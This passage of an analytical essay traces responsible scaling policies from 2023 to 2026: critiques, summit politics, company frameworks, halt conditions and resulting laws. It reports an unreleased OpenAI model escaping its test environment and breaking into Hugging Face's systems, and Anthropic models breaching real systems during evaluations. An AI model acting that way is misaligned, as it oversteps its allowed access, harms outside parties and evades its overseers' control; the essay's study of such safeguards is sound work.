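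A negotiator who needs votes from skeptics has good reason to concentrate on them, but where the middle lies depends on which positions count as the ends. An RSP is in the middle if the ends are a moratorium and carrying on as before, but outside the range if they are a permanent ban and a six-month pause. A commenter similarly objected to the word "pragmatic," arguing that ARC Evals had shown that RSPs were practical but hadn't compared them with a pause or considered the risks of each. The commenter added that doing something practical isn't pragmatic if it predictably raises the risk.

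### What ARC Evals changed on October 26

ARC Evals revised its text a month after publishing it. The copy posted on LessWrong as *Responsible Scaling Policies* still has the original summary, and METR's website now has the revised version.

| Subject | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the first argument | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" |
| Overall claim | "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes | A significant reduction in risk relative to "business as usual", if adoption is wide and the policies are good |
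| Regulation | RSPs as a testbed for later rules, which could include regulation | The same, plus a warning that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and that RSPs are not meant to replace regulation, "now or in the future" |
| What adoption tells outsiders | The developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous | "Ideally", something about how likely the developer is to identify it |

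ARC Evals also removed a sentence saying that it wanted policies that "aren’t unduly burdensome". It added to its explanation of how both sides could accept RSPs, saying with an exclamation mark that this was true only if the tests were accurate enough.

ARC Evals explained in a footnote that readers had worried people might think the group considered RSPs a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause a good substitute for an immediate one that could be achieved "globally and reliably". In the revision, the group addressed the first misunderstanding in the opening paragraphs but the second only in the footnote, where it said that views on pausing varied within the group and referred readers to Christiano and Barnes. An official skimming the page would learn that ARC Evals wanted regulation, but could easily miss that some of the people behind the proposal would have preferred an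 immediate global pause. Campos had asked for a statement about this at the top of the page.

The revised text also describes RSPs as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers". That may well have been the intention, but Hubinger was promoting RSPs as a route to legislation, and ARC Evals' page referred readers to a California state senator and a British minister who had already discussed responsible scaling.

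### The accusation of lying

The harshest attack came on October 24, two days before the revision. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), co-founders of the London AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of deceiving the public. They had talked about pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and found that too many thought it would be great to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but didn't say so. These people considered a stop infeasible, so they asked for something smaller and kept quiet about their real view for fear of losing influence.

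Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever their intention. They cited RSPs as the latest example, because many supporters endorsed the policies far more loudly than they stated their private belief that all AGI progress should stop.

They also said that this had hurt their own campaign. People had told them many times that they were a minority even among safety researchers and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling, and they said that companies racing to build AGI used this against them. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence" and said that others were using his policies to "safety-wash" scaling. They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to say publicly that in a sane world AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

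Within about a day, Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which said that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further than RSPs. Replying to Leahy and Alfour, he said that he had written the post the week before because several people had asked him to, and that he had never hidden his views. On October 27, Karnofsky said that he would pause if it were up to him, also after several people had asked him to be explicit. Neither statement shows that Leahy and Alfour forced a confession, but the order of events gives the critics some support. ARC Evals had published its proposal on September 26, and Karnofsky had been promoting RSPs for months before he said publicly that he would prefer a pause.

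The accusation fits Hubinger less well. He had opened his October 14 post by calling pause advocacy "great". In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, he added that he would "absolutely press" a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years. He said this publicly while working at Anthropic, though he doubted that it was very important for everyone to do so.

Most replies concerned the word "lying". A commenter on the Leahy and Alfour post compared supporting RSPs to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20, because $15 is more likely to pass. This is dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents that preference elsewhere. The comparison addresses the charge of lying, but not the complaint about the effect on other campaigners. If every well-known economist asks for $15, legislators may conclude that nobody serious wants $20, even though no economist has said anything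 false.

Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, clarified the definition of "lying", which remained unconventional. It covered any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. Under this definition, people can lie by omission, by accident, or while sincerely repeating a group's bad arguments. The definition is useful for judging the effects of what people say, but the original post had also accused people of lying "for personal gain", which is a claim about motive. One LessWrong commenter objected that seeking influence in the hope of making the future go well for everyone isn't personal gain in the usual sense.

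Many of the accused may simply not have held the belief they were said to be hiding. One respondent gave rough estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which he said he had not considered carefully. He put it at 35% overall, 25% if an executive order paused scaling in 2024, 5% if a good regulator enforced something like RSPs with the backing of law, and 3% with a full international halt of ten years or more. Someone with these views thinks a global halt is safest but that good regulation would achieve 30 of the 32 percentage points of reduction, so they can work for regulation without pretending. The estimates support voluntary policies much less, because the large reduction depends on a law.

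Another commenter worried that a rule like Leahy and Alfour's would turn ordinary disagreement into evidence of secret dishonesty. A colleague of Christiano's argued that nobody should allege bad faith without strong evidence, because such allegations make further discussion almost impossible. The original post named few people and quoted none of the private conversations it referred to, so readers couldn't check how common the deception was.

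A more sympathetic reader thought the accusation applied better to company leaders. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman was asked about his greatest fear and at first talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators that this was not Altman's worst fear, and when they asked again, Altman spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". The reader considered this a lie of omission, given what Altman had written about extinction. It is a fair example of reticence, but it happened four months before ARC Evals' proposal, so RSPs can't have caused it.

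Some replies to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* claimed that working with companies had made the campaigners' job easier. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that AI might cause extinction, and campaigners quoted them constantly. The replies argued that if Meta and Nvidia had led the field, their leaders might have dismissed the idea as science fiction. The strategy that gave scaling some respectability may therefore also have made fears about it more respectable.

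### Bletchley Park

British officials took up the idea within days. ARC Evals had linked to a speech by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who in September asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces the company's October 5 answers under nine headings, the first of which is "Responsible Capability Scaling".

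On October 27, the same day six companies published their policies, the UK Government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. Its advice on scaling resembles ARC Evals' proposal. A company would assess the risks before developing a model, set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The guide goes further in some respects. Companies would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. After adding safeguards, they would reassess the remaining risk, perhaps against explicit criteria for how much risk was acceptable, which is close to what Campos wanted.

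These measures were optional. The UK government said it was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination, and that companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. But its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, openly said that companies would state the level of danger at which they would slow or "in fact, pause" their work.

So a government had adopted the idea of RSPs without making any of it compulsory, much as the critics had predicted. It's less clear that the policies had displaced anything stronger. Britain had chosen a light-touch approach in a white paper in March 2023, six months before ARC Evals' proposal. Before the summit, the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology developed. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said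 in a speech on October 26 that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. He also said that companies should not mark their own homework, and announced a government institute to test their models. He did not claim that company policies had made laws unnecessary.

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in October 2023, tried to change the agenda and made RSPs its main target. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square with a video of Christiano and Altman talking about the dangers of AI. The sign on the back read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The group's website was anonymous at first, but later identified its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. An ARC employee complained on LessWrong about the initial anonymity, arguing that people who attack others to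 change policy should say who they are. The video also fits poorly with Leahy and Alfour's complaint, because it showed Christiano putting the risk of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the total risk of doom at 50%. He had spoken about the danger, even if he had left things unsaid about stopping.

The slogan on ControlAI's truck was wrong about the proposal, whose first component is limits. ControlAI could reasonably have argued that companies would set the limits too high or fail to respect them.

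The group also commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters on October 18 and 19. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, with 24% opposed, and that 60% supported an international treaty to ban AI "smarter than human". It also reported that some 78% wanted a global watchdog and 74% wanted companies to register large training runs. These majorities favoured a stricter approach than the government's. But the published results include no question about RSPs or conditional pauses, and support for a watchdog is compatible with either an immediate halt or one triggered by tests, so the poll doesn't show which of the two voters would have preferred.

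PauseAI, a protest group, wanted an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI development. After an international day of protests on October 21, it demonstrated at Bletchley Park on the summit's first day. PauseAI (2023) quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as saying that a pause now would be "premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. The protesters wanted new laws, and they also asked companies to support a pause in principle and to say that they would rather not build such systems if not building them were viable. This is close to the candor Leahy and Alfour had asked for.

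The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed along with the European Union. The signatories warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring, monitoring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They endorsed neither RSPs nor a pause.

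The summit discussions credited companies' scaling policies but also raised stronger measures. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the session chairs' summaries from the first day. The summary of Donelan's session on how to "scale capability responsibly" says companies had made significant progress on their scaling policies, but that these were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to regulate. The summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, raises the possibility of tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* likewise describes RSPs as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

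Five weeks after ARC Evals published its proposal, a government minister raised the possibility of a partial pause at a meeting that several AI companies attended. This is some evidence against the claim that responsible scaling policies had made a moratorium too extreme to mention. However, it was only a suggestion in a summary, and no government acted on it.

### ControlAI's claims of success

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says the group ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies. The communiqué contains no such endorsement, but this doesn't show that ControlAI was the reason. Twenty-eight governments had to agree on the text, and they might have left out a term from a handful of companies and evaluators anyway. The governments did ask developers for much of what an RSP is supposed to provide.

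ControlAI also claims to have reversed the endorsement of scaling policies, adding that even the prime minister declined to use the term when asked directly. It doesn't say when this happened or who asked. The claim of a reversal is hard to reconcile with the session summaries the British government published on November 1, which included praise for the companies' scaling policies. The government also stayed interested afterwards, co-hosting the Seoul summit at which companies promised to set thresholds.

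The group lists an October 26 speech in which, by its account, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak recognized AI as a major extinction risk. Sunak quoted the experts who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but he also said that people did not need to lose sleep over it right now. He had his own reasons for talking about the subject, since he was about to host a summit on it.

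ControlAI also describes its opponents loosely. It says that the major laboratories admitted to a 10–25% chance that AGI would wipe out humanity, but that range was Amodei's, and it covered other large catastrophes as well as extinction. Campaigners often simplify, but ControlAI accuses others of misleading the public, so it is fair to check its own claims.

### Evidence that would show an effect

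The critics' case is weaker for the laboratories because none had paused in the six months between the March letter and ARC Evals' proposal, when there were no RSPs to justify continuing. To show that the policies changed anything, a critic would need evidence that pressure for a halt was growing and that an RSP relieved it. This might include board papers showing that directors approved a training run over staff objections because the company had a policy, or former employees' statements that they joined or stayed because of one. Comparing companies with and without policies would be less useful, since there are few companies and the more worried ones adopted policies first.

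The effect on opinion would be easier to measure. A pollster could ask half of a sample whether they supported a moratorium, and ask the other half the same question after describing a conditional pause. If support was clearly lower in the second group, the "middle ground" would have weakened support for a moratorium, as its critics feared. Existing polls can't settle this, though they give no sign that the British public grew comfortable with scaling. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) found 73% in favor of halting the rapid development of superintelligence, but that question differs too much from those of 2023 to establish a trend.

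Public opinion may not be the right test of this charge, since Leahy and Alfour were mostly describing politicians, investors and researchers. Their report that such people kept citing RSPs against them is the most direct evidence anyone offered in 2023. It would be much stronger with names and dates, or with accounts of what the same people had thought before September. Some observers expected the opposite effect. One commenter on the Leahy and Alfour post suggested that their uncompromising demand might serve as a "radical flank", making more moderate restrictions look reasonable and so easier to pass. In that case the two campaigns would have helped each other.

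For governments, the charge depends on whether company policies replaced a stricter rule that officials would otherwise have adopted. Christiano wrote that he had mostly advocated RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. If a ministry had abandoned a draft licensing law and a memo cited the companies' own policies as the reason, that would show he was wrong about at least one government. The published British documents instead give reasons that ministers had held since before RSPs existed.

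## How the policies spread and were tested, 2023 to 2025

Supporters and critics had both made predictions in 2023 that could later be tested. ARC Evals hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and Hubinger expected governments to require such policies once most of the industry had accepted them. Campos expected companies to excuse themselves by pointing to less careful rivals. Other critics thought governments would settle for whatever the companies had already promised.

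### From one company to twelve

OpenAI (2023) released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, less than three months after ARC Evals' proposal. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Three leading developers had policies within eight months of Anthropic's first version, as quickly as ARC Evals had expected.

Later that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined afterwards. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, so a large part of the industry had, on paper, accepted a conditional pause.

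The deadline seems to have worked, but adoption then stopped. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, the same number METR had counted in March. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

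Three of the six (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which also make leading Chinese models, never signed. These gaps limit how much the policies can reduce total risk and give the companies that adopted policies a reason to use the exceptions in them.

### What the companies promised to stop

METR quotes each company's language on halting development and deployment. Half of the policies cover both, but their conditions vary a good deal.

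| Developer | Halts training? | Halts deployment? | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Equivalent temporary measures can take the place of a halt |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | The explicit halt to training lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | By implication | By implication | Gives examples of acceptable risk, but no explicit promise to stop |
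| Meta | Yes | Yes | Training stops only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Lasts until mitigation catches up with the risk |
| G42 | Yes | Restricts it | Inadequate security stops training; inadequate misuse safeguards restrict deployment |
| Magic | Yes | Not in METR's count | Pausing is a last resort, though wide release requires safeguards |
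| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | No | Doesn't state what makes a pause necessary |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Deployment waits for adequate safeguards |
| xAI | No | Yes | Depends on scores in particular tests |
| Naver | No | Yes | Deployment waits for safeguards that have proven effective |
| Cohere | No | No | No halting condition |

Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments, but their own policies leave out the promise not to develop a model whose risks they can't contain. The omission is serious because a company that promises only to delay deployment can still train a dangerous model on poorly protected computers, where a thief could steal its weights.

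Some of the promises that METR counts are also weak. xAI's policy allows it to deploy a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The policy also sets a limit on dishonesty of less than one in two on a test called MASK, so a model could be dishonest in 49% of the test cases and still qualify. These limits are numerical, as Campos had wanted, but neither is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

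The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would not be enough to resume training, because the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

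The clearest promises to stop came from Microsoft and G42, neither of which was training the most capable models in 2025. G42 could presume that a model was below its thresholds if it did worse on relevant tests than another organization's model that had already proved safe. These promises fit Hubinger's argument that companies more readily give up value they might have later, but they are weak evidence of what either company would do with a dangerous model of its own.

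### Exceptions for less careful rivals

Campos's prediction about exceptions came true within a year. Anthropic's first policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, dropped that requirement. According to GovAI, Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protection. An ordinary competitor could meet this description. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

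OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

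OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it requires a confirmed event, not just a forecast. It also requires a public announcement, which ARC Evals had not asked for in 2023. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival may be easy to keep. If the rival has almost no safeguards, modest ones are enough, and the exception then depends mostly on OpenAI's judgment about overall risk.

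OpenAI's leadership makes that judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises them, but under the framework the group can't delay a decision to block it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. Anthropic disclosed four lapses:

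- It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without formally updating the policy, whose wording it considered ambiguous.
- Some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

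The missed deadline was trivial. The weak elicitation was more serious, because the policy relied on tests to find dangerous abilities before anyone else did. A model that fails a test without time to reason may pass when given that time, and an attacker would let it reason. From its own review, Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low and that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

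Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing faults that outsiders could hardly have found. But in three of the four cases, it responded by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, clarified the wording about test tasks, and updated the policy to note the difficulty with the buffer. In the fourth, which concerned elicitation, it began tracking the gaps systematically.

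Each change has a reasonable explanation, and a company should correct a rule that produces worse tests. But these cases also show that a company can easily resolve a conflict between its policy and its practice by rewriting the policy. Anthropic listed the need for more flexibility among its lessons from the year, along with better tracking of compliance.

Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about a model were right.

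### ASL-3 takes effect

The safeguards had their first real test on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 measures with the release of Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such weapons. This was close to the sample limit ARC Evals had written in 2023. A model that crossed the threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft.

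Anthropic had described its plans for both in October 2024. It planned four layers of protection against misuse. The first was vetting customers who needed looser restrictions for legitimate work. The second was a set of classifiers, separate models that would read requests and answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones. The third was another set of classifiers that would examine conversations afterwards, when they could check more slowly and thoroughly without delaying the user. The fourth was a procedure for quickly finding and fixing jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

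To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access, which would require a second person's approval and a physical security key. Other measures included dividing sensitive information among staff, testing the defenses with simulated attacks, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on May 14, eight days before the activation. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, such as employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and published it openly, as its rules required. But the original ASL-3 standard was meant to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely, and a skilled employee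 acting alone is a non-state attacker, so the standard Anthropic met was easier than the original.

The activation still supports some of what the endorsers had predicted. Christiano had thought it very likely that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, and it did. Anthropic had expected the ASL-3 requirements to become difficult constraints within a year or two, and it activated them after 20 months. Karnofsky later emphasized how much effort the safeguards had taken, which suggests that the policy made the company work on them.

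OpenAI similarly set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

However, the activation could not show whether Anthropic would pause, because the safeguards were ready when it needed them. If safeguards were late, version 2.2 allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic had paid for the safeguards, but in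 May 2025 it did not have to give up a finished model or risk a rival overtaking it while it waited.

GovAI points out that the policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic nevertheless activated the safeguards while still unsure whether a model had crossed one. In February 2026, by contrast, still under version 2.2, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Caution was therefore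 a small burden in this case too, and Anthropic had not yet had to choose between breaking its policy and accepting a long delay.

### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

By the end of 2025, no developer had publicly reported halting training because a model crossed one of its policy's thresholds. The closest case was at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where the policy was only part of the reason.

During an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers took about a week to discover the breach, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report by 杨 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had tools that could have detected the model's intentions but had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model.

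OpenAI then halted several kinds of work, for overlapping reasons. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the breach. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

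OpenAI resumed that run on August 28. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release. The resumed run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI had not rushed its results into this release.

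It is hard to tell how much of this happened because of the Preparedness Framework. The restrictions on Astra in early August followed directly from the possible Critical rating. In its September account, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, while in its August account it gives both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said no single event had been decisive, 杨 reports. He described accumulating research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment as the models improved faster than expected. Pachocki added that some of the new protections went beyond the framework.

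OpenAI did stop some training when its safeguards were inadequate, which is evidence for the endorsers. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", an immediate sacrifice of the kind skeptics had doubted companies would make. It used the time to improve its safeguards by isolating its research systems more strictly and requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

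But the warning came from an accident that caused harm during an evaluation, whereas ARC Evals' proposal relied on dangerous-capability evaluations to detect dangers before they caused harm. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

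OpenAI was also late in updating its policy. In April 2025, it had said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios reported that on August 18, 2026, the company was still rewriting the framework, though it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI planned to consult government agencies and outside safety groups on testing, but it decided for itself when its safeguards were sufficient to resume training and release the model. Aguirre had objected to this arrangement in 2023. Nothing published shows that OpenAI ended its pause too early, but no outside body could have stopped it from doing so.

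### What the laws took from the policies

Hubinger had expected governments to turn the policies into law, and in 2025 they began to. GovAI calls companies' frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. SB 53 and the European code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, both contain a version of each of ARC Evals' five components.

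| ARC Evals' component | European code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached | A published account of the thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
| Protections | Safeguards that hold up against deliberate attack | A published account of the safeguards |
| Evaluation | The best available methods for bringing out a model's abilities, with lighter tests throughout its life | Published summaries of risk assessments for each new model |
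| Response | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Review the assessments when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Accountability | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

Some of the code's details go back to Anthropic's first policy. The code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, which is a simpler form of Anthropic's promise to define the next ASL before needing it. It also lets developers schedule their lighter tests by time or training computation, much as Anthropic had done.

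The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

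The European code comes closest to a compulsory pause. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding. This covers training as well as release, so it is stricter than the policies of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere. But each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, and a company can decline to sign the code.

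California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it has published, but does not require it to stop at any particular level of danger. METR quotes the European code, but not SB 53, in its comparison of conditions for halting development. If a developer's framework includes a promise to pause, breaking that promise could break the law. Leaving the promise out avoids this liability, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer commitments.

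Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices match SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover its own approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the courts accept this division, a state could enforce the legal document but perhaps not a promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary one.

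### A minimum or a maximum

The laws support the claim that voluntary policies lead to regulation. Within about two years of ARC Evals' proposal, California and the European Union had rules with the same structure, and the drafters could draw on a dozen published policies. Some regulation would probably have come anyway, since the European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before these policies existed. The policies' influence is clearer in the content of the rules than in the decision to regulate.

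The critics can point out that these rules require little that leading companies had not already accepted. The American laws rely on developers to write their own frameworks, and the European code lets each company judge which risks are acceptable. California had also considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies on companies' published frameworks.

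That sequence fits the critics' prediction but doesn't show that the policies caused it. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. Technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, and they would have had reason to do so even without scaling policies. A milder law may have been the only kind that could pass.

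As legislators return to the subject, it should become clearer whether the company policies set a minimum or a maximum for regulation. If they set a maximum, later laws would add little to what companies already did. Less than a year after California passed SB 53, Illinois added independent audits, which go beyond what most company policies contained in 2025. This is slight evidence against Campos, who expected officials to leave a weak framework alone once it looked good enough. But the audits will not start until 2028, and none of the four sets of rules has a public authority decide in advance which capabilities should stop a company from training its next model.

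## Anthropic drops its implied pause, and company leaders propose shared limits, 2026

Anthropic's first policy implied that the company would stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that general promise. By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross.

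### The earlier revisions

Anthropic had already removed other parts of its 2023 design. The autonomy threshold was the part of the policy closest to ARC Evals' own research, and it had the clearest pass mark. Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned it into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer become compulsory. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that the abilities it had first chosen didn't call for ASL-3 protection.

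In version 2.1 of its policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. This reasoning is a sensible objection to numbered levels, but the old promise had barred the company from training an ASL-3 model before writing the tests for ASL-4. Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards about seven weeks after dropping the promise.

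### Plans for one company and advice for all

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations cover four kinds of capability and describe what Anthropic thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
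|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
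| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and published reports | Protection against leading states and malicious insiders, and strong evidence that the models lack dangerous goals |

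For the first capability, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest for automated research, where it recommends results but promises activities, such as research projects and record-keeping. Anthropic could finish every listed project and still hold model weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

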